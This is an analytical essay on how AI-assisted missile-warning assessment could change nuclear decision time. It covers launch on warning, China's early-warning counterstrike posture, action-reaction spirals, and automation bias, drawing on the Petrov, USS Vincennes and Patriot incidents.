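Extra warning can let commanders wait before ordering an attack, as it did with SAC's bombers. In 1958 Eisenhower approved a procedure called positive control, under which bombers could take off on warning and fly to holding points near Soviet territory, where they would wait for an order to attack or return to base. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes how SAC placed more and more of its force on 15-minute alert over the same period. Fifteen minutes was also the least warning that planners expected from the radars, and the two figures are probably connected.

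A bomber in the air is much harder to destroy than one on a runway, and the president can still call it back. He can therefore launch bombers within minutes to protect part of his force, then use the remaining time to find out whether the attack is real. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, bomber crews could therefore go to their aircraft without committing anyone to war. Under Reagan's directive on nuclear policy, the United States would be prepared to launch its "recallable bomber forces" on warning, but it would not rely on launch on warning "in an irrevocable manner".

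The bombers also posed risks. Hays reports that Air Force generals authorized flights of nuclear-armed bombers near Soviet borders without explicit presidential approval, and that some of Kennedy's advisers felt they were losing control of the forces during the Cuban missile crisis. An adversary could also mistake a defensive take-off for the start of an attack. The National Security Archive notes that Soviet leaders complained to Washington after hearing about the November 1979 alarm.

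Still, the bomber example suggests that if a government wanted AI to lengthen deliberation, its leaders would need something useful and reversible to do with an early warning, such as sending bombers into the air or moving the president to a safer place. Otherwise they may use the extra minutes mainly to launch missiles.

### Whether faster analysis would have the same effect

The satellites nearly doubled officials' warning time and made launch on warning practical. Faster analysis would save far less time, 90 seconds in the illustrative budget and at most 3 minutes in Blair's timeline.

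For a 30-minute flight, automated assessment would save too little time to create a new option, and the United States can already launch on warning. The time its missiles need to escape sets the deadline, so finishing the assessment sooner doesn't move the deadline earlier. An American president would probably keep most of the minutes saved, unless officers used them to check the software. The missile-warning precedent is weakest here because the United States has already accepted most of the drawbacks of launch on warning.

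Faster analysis is more worrying for shorter flights. With a 15-minute flight, the time budget leaves the president no time to decide unless officers skip the second sensor and use the faster analysis, in which case he has 30 seconds. Planners could then see launching on warning as workable where it had been impossible. When analysts found in 1981 that 3.5 minutes was not enough, the Reagan administration kept the option and looked for faster command systems. A future government that acquired AI might do the same, so even a saving too small to help a president think could change the plans.

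Satellites gave officials better grounds for acting early because they detected launches that radars could not yet detect. Faster analysis software adds no new evidence and only produces a conclusion sooner from existing data.

But AI could affect objections to an early launch as the satellites did. In 1960 and 1969 officials worried about false alarms at least as much as about time. SAC's planners expected better warning systems, as well as quicker procedures, to make the objections fade. Software that developers presented as more accurate could weaken the same objections even if it saved no time.

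The McDonnell Douglas study called the chance that two different kinds of sensor would falsely report the same attack "infinitesimal". That may have been true of the sensors, but the false attack warning of November 1979 came from the computers that displayed the data.

The precedent probably applies best to a state in a position like America's in 1970, with vulnerable missiles and an improving warning system. Horowitz and colleagues expect vulnerable states like this to be the most willing to automate early warning. If such a state adds new sensors and faster software together, as China may be doing, it could gain enough time to make launch on warning practical. Its leaders would then have to choose, as American officials did, between launching sooner and making their forces safe enough to wait.

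## How an adversary's response could use up the time gained

In the 1970s, the United States used extra warning time for a faster launch plan. Critics of AI in missile warning argue that even if a government chose not to do this with the minutes AI saves, its rivals' reactions, which it can't control, could use them up.

### The steps of the argument

Suppose the United States starts using AI to assess warnings faster. Chinese officials can't inspect the software, so they judge it from American statements and from the sensors and weapons they can observe. They may conclude that the United States is preparing to destroy their missiles in a first strike, or that they would have less time to react in a crisis. If so, they might plan to launch sooner or buy weapons that would arrive faster. American officers notice the change and look for ways to act faster themselves.

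In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a similar spiral, in which each side considers attacking first because it fears that the other is about to. AI could feed such a spiral, and RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) makes the general point that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly controls nuclear weapons.

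A lot depends on how the rival responds, because the possible responses affect different people's time.

| Rival's response | American president | Rival's leader |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys missiles that arrive sooner | Less time | No direct change |
| Prepares to blind American warning satellites | Less time if they fail | No direct change |
| Plans to launch on warning | Same time, but more danger from the rival's false alarms | Less time |
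| Builds more missiles or hides them better | No direct change | More time, if he trusts them to survive |

The argument that the rival's response uses up the saved minutes applies fully only to the top two rows. If the rival plans to launch on warning, the president keeps his minutes, but the world may still be more dangerous. If the rival hides its missiles better, both leaders may be able to wait, although the extra weapons could also cause alarm.

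### Counting the minutes

A simple sum combines the rival's response with the change in launch plans at home:

Minutes kept = minutes saved × (1 − share spent on posture − share cancelled by the adversary)

Suppose AI saves 3 minutes, the most that Blair's timeline allows. If planners adopt a launch plan whose earlier deadline uses up half of that saving, and the adversary's faster missiles cancel another quarter of it, the president gains 3 × (1 − 0.5 − 0.25) = 0.75 minutes, or 45 seconds. If the missiles cancel three-quarters instead, he has 45 seconds less than he had without AI.

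He breaks even when the two shares add up to 1. For the United States, which already has a launch-on-warning option, the share spent on posture is probably small, so the result depends mostly on how the adversary responds.

The adversary's share can be much larger than 1, because the time a new weapon removes isn't proportional to the time the software saved. If an adversary that had relied on missiles with a 30-minute flight adds some with a 15-minute flight, the president loses 15 minutes in the worst case. That is five times the 3 minutes saved, so even with no change of posture, the net change in his time is 3 × (1 − 0 − 5) = −12 minutes.

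But only the share of the adversary's response that AI provoked should count against the time gained. If the adversary would have deployed those missiles anyway, the president is in a bad position with or without the software, but has 3 more minutes with it. The share could even be negative, because an adversary that expects its surprise attack to be spotted at once might not bother to buy weapons with a shorter flight time.

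The sum also covers only one country. Suppose the American president keeps his 45 seconds, but a rival that used to wait for an attack to land now plans to launch before impact. Its leader may then have a few minutes to decide instead of hours. The sum is still positive for the United States, but the two leaders together have far less time, and either could start a war by mistake.

### The 90-second scenario

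China is the main test case for the argument. On 23 November 2026 The New York Times published an investigation of what Chinese researchers fear from American military AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that Chris Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and spoke to experts and former American officials.

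Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision process from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less" if it built AI and other technologies into its decision systems. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* calls this scenario hypothetical. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the investigation includes no official statement from Beijing and doesn't show that AI can already find Chinese missiles.

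The 90 seconds in the Chinese scenario is the length of the whole process, whereas the 90 seconds in the illustrative time budget is the time that faster analysis saved.

The researchers' starting figure of 15 to 30 minutes also matches Hays's estimate of the total warning time for an intercontinental attack. A president would have only part of that time to think, seven minutes in Blair's timeline, so the two researchers may be comparing a whole warning window with a single fast decision. A president who could decide in 90 seconds would not have to, because if the missiles were 30 minutes away and his staff were ready sooner, he could use the remaining time to ask questions.

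The scenario makes more sense as a fear about an American attack. Some Chinese missiles ride on trucks that survive by moving and hiding. Suppose a launcher is in the open for 30 minutes while it drives to a new hiding place, and an American missile takes 15 minutes to reach it. If the Americans need 15 minutes to decide and send the order after spotting the launcher, their missile lands just as the launcher gets under cover. If they need only 90 seconds, it lands after 16.5 minutes, with the launcher still on the road. To be safe, the crew would have to cut its time in the open by almost half.

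This calculation favors the attacker because it assumes that American sensors spot the launcher as soon as it moves and never lose track of it, which Horowitz doubts will be easy. It also assumes that the president has already decided to start a war. A president planning a first strike would have days to think about it, so targeting is the step that has to be fast. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that Beijing fears the United States could strike as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to UDN.

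American statements probably contribute to the fear. UDN notes that China's missile force is watching Strategic Command closely and that the command has said it wants AI to improve its decisions. General Cotton wanted the speed for planning, but a Chinese planner who can't see the system can't easily tell whether it would also help the United States attack first.

Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University, told the Times that China has to consider an extreme case in which the United States relies on AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation. He said these risks weigh heavily in China's strategic calculations, but a scholar's account is weaker evidence than a change in Chinese forces or procedures.

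### China's early-warning counterstrike

Chinese strategists traditionally saw little need for missile warning because, if enough weapons could survive an attack, leaders could wait for it to land and then retaliate. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025) finds that China is now probably adopting a posture it calls early-warning counterstrike. The Pentagon treats this as another name for launch on warning.

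The evidence on China's early-warning counterstrike posture is mostly about equipment. China is believed to have three early-warning satellites, although it says they are for telecommunications, and it has built large radars similar to the American ones that watch for submarine-launched missiles. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 2024 that China was bringing its newer silos into the posture, but how many it will keep on high alert is uncertain. Cheng cites an estimate by Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, that early-warning counterstrike would leave Chinese leaders "a couple of minutes of deliberation before impact".

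A launch on a false alarm would be especially awkward for China because its leaders would unintentionally break their pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Cheng finds that China's military exercises and official documents still broadly follow this pledge.

The size of that danger depends partly on whether China requires two kinds of sensor to agree. China has both infrared satellites and radars, so it could have such a rule, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably has no robust one. Chinese military researchers have concentrated on combining data from different sensors, often with machine learning, to recognize missiles faster. Richter and Tom worry that operators under pressure would rely on a single high-confidence result instead of checking whether two separate systems agree. They also mention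 that a research director in China's missile force won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

They are inferring secret procedures from technical papers, and they admit that nobody can assess this with high confidence. Engineers who write about sensor fusion may have no say in what the leadership requires before a launch. Some Chinese experts have also publicly warned about false alarms. One wrote in the military's newspaper in 2021 that the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 were a reason not to automate retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised their readiness.

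Several Chinese analysts believe that AI in early warning would help tell real attacks from false ones and give their own leaders more time to decide. American supporters make the same argument about the American system. Analysts in each country can therefore expect AI to give their own leader more time while fearing its effects on the other side.

### Why China might choose speed

Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) analyzed 904 Chinese technical texts on AI. As Richter and Tom summarize it, the writers were mainly concerned with avoiding missed attacks, unlike American military analysts.

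In an interview with The Diplomat, the EastWest Institute's *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy* (2018), Saalman said Chinese writers worried that a new weapon or precision strike would catch their country off guard before it could respond. But military planners also recognized that an adversary could cause a false alarm by feeding false information into their systems. Saalman found relatively little discussion of keeping a person in the loop in the journals she surveyed, and wondered whether a person would have time to intervene anyway.

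A country with a small arsenal has good reason to fear missing an attack, because one successful strike might destroy almost all of its weapons. This reason has probably become weaker for China since 2018. According to Cheng, the Pentagon estimated that China had about 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2024. If more of the force would survive an undetected attack, Chinese leaders can demand more evidence before they act.

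The illustrative error rates used earlier also suggest that speed is not worth the loss of reliability, because requiring a second, independent sensor to agree made a peacetime alarm far more trustworthy and added only about one missed attack in a hundred. A leader with survivable forces should readily accept that added risk, but one who expects a missed attack to destroy his whole arsenal might not.

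Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how two Chinese scholars made the action-reaction argument in a 2018 report from Tsinghua University. They argued that AI would put more pressure on leaders to strike first if it made retaliation less credible, even if it couldn't destroy all of a country's retaliatory forces. The resulting arms race might push countries to deploy unsafe AI.

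The same Tsinghua report also gives reasons to doubt that the spiral is inevitable. It suggests that better reconnaissance could give leaders more reliable information about each other. It also suggests that countries could protect their retaliatory forces by strengthening their silos to withstand a first strike, or by deceiving or attacking the other side's sensors.

An attack on American sensors could greatly shorten the president's decision time. China would presumably aim at the systems that track its launchers, but if the attack also disabled the infrared warning satellites, the United States would have to rely on its radars. In the illustrative budget, the president would then lose the 14 minutes that the satellites provide, more than nine times what faster analysis saves.

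### Whether China needs to match American speed

A country that can retaliate after an attack doesn't have to decide as quickly as its opponent. A US system that assessed a warning in 90 seconds would not threaten a Chinese submarine that nobody has found. China test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the country has about 600 warheads, with more in production.

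China has also built about 320 silos in its northern deserts. An attacker that assigned two warheads to each would need 640, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 the United States has deployed. That makes a disarming strike harder, but missiles in silos may be destroyed if they aren't launched before the attack lands, the same problem that creates most of the time pressure in the United States. Chinese leaders can let that deadline pass if they trust their submarines and mobile launchers to survive. If they think AI will soon find those too, they have more reason to launch the silo missiles early.

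The secure-forces reply therefore holds as long as the forces are secure and leaders believe they are. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) argues that gaps in perception increasingly shape the nuclear relationship between China and the United States, more than deliberate design does. If he is right, a 90-second scenario could influence Chinese planning even if the United States has nothing like it.

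China also has reasons for its build-up that have little to do with AI. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that since the 1960s the size and shape of the force have followed leaders' judgments about their main adversary. He sees the present growth as an old strategy applied to a new adversary. Cheng reviews other explanations, including American missile defences, a possible war over Taiwan, Xi Jinping's ambitions for China as a great power, and a political system in which few people can question his plans.

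The timing supports this reply. China's official military strategy called for better early warning and rapid response in 2015, and analysts found the new silo fields in 2021. General Cotton's remarks about AI and "decision space" came in 2024. American AI in missile warning can't explain China's posture, because China was already preparing that posture before there was much such AI to see.

AI may still have been a factor, since the 2018 Tsinghua report shows that Chinese scholars were already worried about AI tracking mobile launchers three years before the silo fields came to light. But their concern was about American reconnaissance, and there is little evidence that faster assessment of an incoming attack worried them as much. AI could also affect what China does next. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the Times suggested that the fear might make Beijing less willing to limit its arsenal.

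AI has probably contributed almost nothing to China's posture so far. It could contribute more to future changes, but any estimate of how much is a guess for now.

### When faster warning threatens a rival

Software that only recognizes incoming missiles gives a rival little to fear unless the rival plans to attack. China says it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, so faster American recognition of a Chinese launch doesn't by itself put Chinese missiles at risk. But those missiles would be at greater risk if the same tools helped the United States find them before launch.

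A program that merges satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports might help an officer confirm a launch and might also help an analyst find a hidden launcher. The software that the Defense Innovation Unit asked for in 2026 would combine these kinds of data. It is meant to detect and track threats, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether it could also find launchers.

Earlier and more accurate tracking also gives missile defence interceptors a better chance, and a country that expects to retaliate with a small surviving force has to worry about how many of its missiles would get through. Saalman notes that China's November 2025 white paper on arms control lists "missile penetration" alongside early warning and rapid response among the capabilities the country is building. So even a tool meant purely for defence could make Chinese retaliation less credible.

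These worries are older than the recent progress in AI. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese experts have long feared that conventional precision weapons could be used to attack their nuclear forces. One wrote in 2019 that the growing American ability to detect, track and attack missiles was weakening mutual vulnerability, the condition in which neither side can escape retaliation. AI would make this existing problem worse, but removing AI from missile warning wouldn't solve it.

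The United States could reduce the overlap by keeping the warning software separate from targeting and saying so publicly, though the separation would be difficult to prove. Inspectors can count silos, but they would struggle to verify what a classified program does, and an update could give it a new function. American officials may also not want to give up the military benefits of sharing the data.

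### The comparison with high-frequency trading

Writers on AI and war often compare a military race for speed with high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell in fractions of a second. Economists have measured the trading race. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When the price of one moves, the price of the other is briefly out of date, and the fastest trader can profit from the gap.

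The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from it hardly changed. Traders had spent heavily to become faster, including $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13. Their spending raised the speed a trader needed to win the opportunity, but didn't eliminate it.

Competition for speed in trading resembles the pessimistic account of nuclear warning, in which both sides spend money on speed and neither gains time. But the reward in trading depends entirely on being faster than someone else. A president's time to consider a missile warning is limited by the missile's flight time, which doesn't change when the adversary buys new computers. The president loses time only if the adversary changes its weapons or interferes with the sensors.

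A trader who loses a race to a faster rival gets nothing, while a slower nuclear state with submarines can still retaliate. Traders also get feedback thousands of times a day, so they know at once if a rival has overtaken them, but nuclear planners have to guess. Planners may race less because they see no daily losses, or more because they imagine the worst.

The trading comparison fits the hunt for mobile launchers much better. One side tries to find and fire on the launchers before the other can move and hide them, so a few minutes gained by one side are lost by the other. If AI leads to a speed race between nuclear powers, it will more likely start there than in the assessment of warnings.

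Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed ending the trading race by having exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them all together. A trader who was a thousandth of a second faster would then gain almost nothing. Nuclear states could similarly reduce the reward for speed by relying on forces that a quick attack couldn't destroy. But no authority can impose this change on nuclear powers the way an exchange can impose a rule on its traders.

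### What Washington, Beijing and Moscow have agreed

In a nonbinding statement in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to UDN, no official talks on AI in nuclear decisions had followed by November 2026. China's white paper of November 2025 went back to more general language about human control over "relevant weapons systems" and did not single out nuclear weapons. Saalman takes this as a sign that the Chinese position could change, though the wording may just reflect the paper's wider subject.

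On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américane*, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions that use AI. UDN reports that the summit did not discuss AI in nuclear weapons. Both reports can be right, because Bessent was describing an understanding between two of the three leaders and spoke about military decisions in general.

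As reported, neither the Lima statement nor the Shenzhen announcements address speed. They don't limit missiles with short flight times or restrict launch on warning, and the 90-second process that the Chinese researchers fear could comply with both.

The three governments could use the new dialogue to discuss speed. They could agree to keep missile submarines further from each other's coasts, or not to interfere with warning satellites. In the illustrative budget, moving a submarine back far enough to add 5 minutes to its missiles' flight would give the other side's president more time than AI could save him, even under Blair's timeline. Such a promise would be very hard to verify, because submarines are useful only if they stay hidden. A promise not to interfere with warning satellites might be easier to check, since the satellites' owner would probably notice if they stopped working. Russia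 and the United States would benefit from it, and so would China, now that it has its own warning satellites.

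## When people defer to the machine

If planners don't change the launch plan and adversaries don't react, faster assessment gives the president more time to decide. Many critics expect that he wouldn't use it, because he would accept the computer's assessment almost as soon as it appeared.

The usual evidence comes from three emergencies in which people had only minutes to judge the output of a warning or tracking system. In 1983 a Soviet officer rejected a false missile warning. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser misread a correct display and shot down an airliner. In 2003 the crew of an American missile battery trusted a wrong classification and shot down a British jet. Only the last case looks much like deference to a machine, and even that one is less clear than it first appears.

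### Automation bias and its look-alikes

Amoroso and colleagues define automation bias as a tendency to go along with a decision-support system despite warning signs or available information that contradict it. It takes two forms, both found in flight-simulator experiments that Horowitz and colleagues cite. People may follow a wrong prompt against their own training, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. In missile warning, the first mistake would mean treating a false alarm as an attack, and the second would mean overlooking a real attack because no alert appeared.

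By this definition a wrong decision isn't enough to prove bias. The person must also have had some reason to doubt the machine and failed to act on it. People can make the same mistakes in other ways:

- **Justified reliance.** They trust a system because it is right far more often than they would be without it, and this time it is wrong.
- **Following procedure.** Their orders tell them to act when a certain symbol appears, so they act whether or not they believe it.
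- **Seeing what they expect.** They are so sure of what is happening that they misread a display, even a correct one.

One rough test is whether the person would have made the same mistake if a trusted colleague had reported the same thing. If so, the problem is probably hurry or trust in general, and removing the computer wouldn't solve it.

Deference also depends on the machine's record. Horowitz and colleagues cite research showing that after a mistake, people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person. Officers who had lived through several false alarms would probably check the next warning carefully. A system that almost never failed would give them little reason to check, so better software is likely to produce more deference. Most of that deference would be justified, but when the system did fail, fewer people would be looking for the error.

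### How a leader could have more minutes and use fewer

Amoroso and colleagues draw on Kahneman's distinction between quick and slow judgment to argue that people are likely to defer more when time is short. A hurried person tends to build a story from the information in front of him and neglect what is missing. A warning screen shows him the machine's verdict, but the best evidence against it may be the absence of a radar track that should have appeared. People also tend to stay close to the first estimate they hear.

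Fear of blame also encourages people to defer to the machine. An operator who wrongly overrides the system is personally answerable for the mistake, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the software. These explanations are plausible, but Amoroso and colleagues apply them to military decisions mostly by argument and describe the evidence from combat as anecdotal.

In the illustrative time budget, faster analysis raised the president's available time from 6 minutes to 7.5. Suppose that without the software he would spend 3 minutes asking whether the attack was real and 3 deciding what to do. With it, he hears that the system has high confidence in the warning, skips the questions about whether the attack is real, and decides after 3 minutes. He has 25% more time available but uses half as much as before. To think for as long as he did without the software, he would have to use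 80% of the new total.

A leader who accepts the machine's assessment without questioning it uses fewer minutes, which isn't always worse. If the assessment is right, he loses little by skipping the questions, and he might quickly decide to wait. The danger is in the false alarms that questions would have exposed. If they would have exposed half of the false alarms that reached him, skipping the questions doubles the number still undetected when he decides.

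### Petrov, 1983

One night in September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. According to Horowitz and colleagues, a siren sounded and the system gave the report its highest level of confidence. Petrov later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

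The small number of missiles and the lack of radar confirmation gave Stanislav Petrov reason to doubt the alarm, and he also had reason to distrust the system itself. The Soviet Union had rushed it into service, according to Todd DePastino of the Veterans Breakfast Club, an American veterans' group. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that the program meant to filter out sunlight reflected from clouds had failed.

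Accounts of how long Petrov had vary. DePastino writes that the first warhead was due in 12 minutes. In an account held by the National Security Archive, Petrov could relax only about 23 minutes after his decision, when the missiles should have landed. The longer figure fits an intercontinental flight better. Petrov said he felt as if he were sitting in a hot frying pan, according to the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of failures involving automated systems. Another officer was shouting at him to stay calm and do his job.

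Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. DePastino writes that he did nothing instead of starting the reporting sequence, while Horowitz and colleagues say he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. If he did report a malfunction while thinking the odds were 50/50, he claimed more certainty than he had. The decision was still reasonable, because five missiles couldn't have destroyed the Soviet arsenal and waiting for radar would have risked little even if the attack had been real. The same report would have been much harder to defend if the screen had shown 500 missiles.

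DePastino writes that a warning from Petrov would have gone to his headquarters, then to the general staff, and finally to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who would have had to approve retaliation. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that retaliation required several sources to confirm an attack, according to a Wikipedia passage reposted by RallyPoint, a social network for military personnel. This is a weak source, and Russia had an interest in making the claim. But if it is true, the lack of a radar track might have stopped the process even if Petrov had passed the warning on. Other safeguards probably remained after him, but he kept a false alarm from reaching people who knew less about the satellites and would have had less time to decide.

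Petrov's case shows that a person can reject a high-confidence automated warning within minutes, but not how often people would. He is famous because he was right, and he was judging a new system that he already distrusted. A more reliable system would have given him less reason to doubt the warning.

Petrov's treatment afterwards wouldn't have encouraged other officers to follow his example. RFE/RL reports that his superiors questioned him intensely and at first praised him, but later reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him. According to the passage on RallyPoint, he said he was neither rewarded nor punished.

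### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The main record is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The American military was investigating itself, and its senior officers put much of the blame on Iran, but investigators could compare the crew's recollections with the ship's computer data tapes.

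The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their position, speed and height, but it did not identify what kind of aircraft they were. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that people still had to judge that.

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran used for both civilian and military flights, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator briefly picked up an identification signal that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators think his equipment was still set to the area around the airfield, so it may have caught a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system recorded only the code that the airliner was sending. Even so, the crew entered the aircraft as an F-14, and their guess appeared on the large screen in front of the captain as if it were information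 from the computer.

As the airliner approached, several crew members became convinced that it was diving towards them. The tapes show that it climbed the whole way.

| Distance from the ship | Height the system recorded | What one crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nautical miles | About 10,000 feet | Already losing height |
| 15 nautical miles | About 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 12 nautical miles | 12,370 feet | 7,800 feet and descending |
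| 8 nautical miles (impact) | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

These accounts come from different people's memories, and some may be unreliable. The system did record a height of around 7,800 feet, but only after the missiles had hit and the aircraft was falling. A few witnesses may have remembered that reading correctly but thought it came earlier.

Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. The crew had heard warnings of an Iranian attack over the holiday weekend and believed that a fighter was coming at them, and in that state "the mind may reject incongruent data". A petty officer kept calling out, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending. The captain's chief air-defence adviser passed this on without looking at the console in front of him, which showed the true height. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people"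 he knew to be reliable.

The crew of the Vincennes relied on one another's reports when they would have done better to trust the ship's computer. Supporters of AI can fairly cite the case in their favour, because software that detected the contradiction between the two and alerted the crew that the aircraft was climbing might have saved 290 lives.

The captain, Will Rogers, had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited more than a minute longer because it was giving off no radar signals. During that time he heard the reports that the aircraft was descending, so the delay left him with worse information. Earlier, an officer had jumped up and said that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers's attention was mostly on the gunboats, and the large screen couldn't show height as it changed.

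Senior commanders disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it made the difference, because only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. He believed Rogers would have treated any unidentified aircraft on that course as hostile. If Crowe was right, the decisive factor was the rule that let Rogers assume the aircraft was a threat until someone proved otherwise, which nobody did.

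The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and read its height correctly. Some of them thought it was an Iranian airliner, and their captain decided it was no threat to his ship. The judgment must have been easier for them because they weren't fighting gunboats and the aircraft wasn't heading towards them.

Crowe also noted that Aegis's long-range radar normally gives a captain more time, but couldn't here because the airfield was so close. Rogers had less than five minutes from when he learned of the aircraft. A president facing a missile launched from a nearby submarine would have the same problem.

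### Patriot, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a US Army Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. The Patriot battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery.

According to the British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because engineers had written them to cover missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. A descending Tornado fitted them. The jet also failed to answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The inquiry concluded that the jet's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the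 cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could see little of the wider air picture. They followed the rules for self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed.

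Another Patriot battery shot down an American fighter and killed its pilot, bringing the death toll to three. Fox News reported that in another incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American jet, and the jet's pilot bombed the radar.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this design suited a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very rare error was likely to hit a friendly aircraft. This is the base-rate problem described earlier, and in this case it led to deaths.

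Trusting the system also worked. The batteries engaged all nine missiles, and the board counted eight clear successes and one probable one. The other two of the eleven engagements it described were against friendly aircraft. The board proposed giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

Army investigators blamed automation bias for both shootdowns and found a culture of "trusting the system without question", according to Horowitz and colleagues. The British findings suggest a more mixed explanation. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules and had almost no contrary information to consult. It could have waited a few seconds longer, but its training discouraged that. Much of the bias seems to lie with the organization, which had largely decided to defer to the machine before the Tornado took off, by writing broad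 criteria and teaching crews to act on them quickly.

A government could build deference to software into its nuclear warning system. If procedures let the software declare an attack with high confidence, and exercises teach everyone to start planning a response when it does, officials will have deferred to the machine before the president hears of the warning.

### Whether a president resembles a console operator

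None of these cases involved a head of state. The president's position differs from that of the people at the consoles in several ways.

| | Petrov | Captain of the Vincennes | Patriot crew | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the information arrived | On his own screen | Mainly through his officers | On their own screens | Through a briefing by senior officers |
| Time to decide | Minutes | Less than 5 minutes | About 1 minute | About 7 minutes in Blair's timeline |
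| Expected action if in doubt | Pass the warning on | Fire before the aircraft got too close | Fire in self-defence | None laid down |

The last row probably matters most. Rogers and the Patriot crew believed they would die if they wrongly held fire. A president can hold fire and still retaliate from submarines. His position becomes more like theirs if he thinks the incoming missiles are aimed at Washington, or if his advisers treat the loss of the silo missiles as unacceptable.

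The captain of the Vincennes is the closest match to a president, because he too depended on what trusted people told him. Advisers are usually the main reason to expect a president to do better than an operator, since a dozen experienced people on a conference call should notice things that one tired officer would miss. On the Vincennes, though, four crew members reported the same descent, and Crowe couldn't tell whether they had reached that view independently. If every adviser is looking at the same fused assessment, a president may hear several people repeat the machine's conclusion, which would sound like independent agreement.

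Blair said key advisers often failed to join the call in time. In that case, the president might hear mainly from the officers closest to the warning system.

A president could be more or less prone than a console operator to defer to the machine. No superior can punish him for ignoring a computer, so fear of blame should weigh less on him. But his advisers are exposed to blame, since a general who wrongly tells him that a warning is false may lose the country its silo missiles. A president also has far less practice than a Patriot crew, which trains on its equipment for a living. He may know almost nothing about how the warning system reaches its conclusions or where it tends to fail.

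*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an anonymous commentary published by AI Frontiers, argues that political leaders would never blindly follow an AI's advice "contrary to their own judgment". It argues that they are too confident in themselves and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. That seems right about whether to retaliate, a political and moral question on which every leader will have a view. It is less convincing about whether missiles are in the air, because a president has no judgment of his own on that question for the machine to contradict. He could keep full control of the decision to retaliate and still rely completely on the software for the most important fact behind it.

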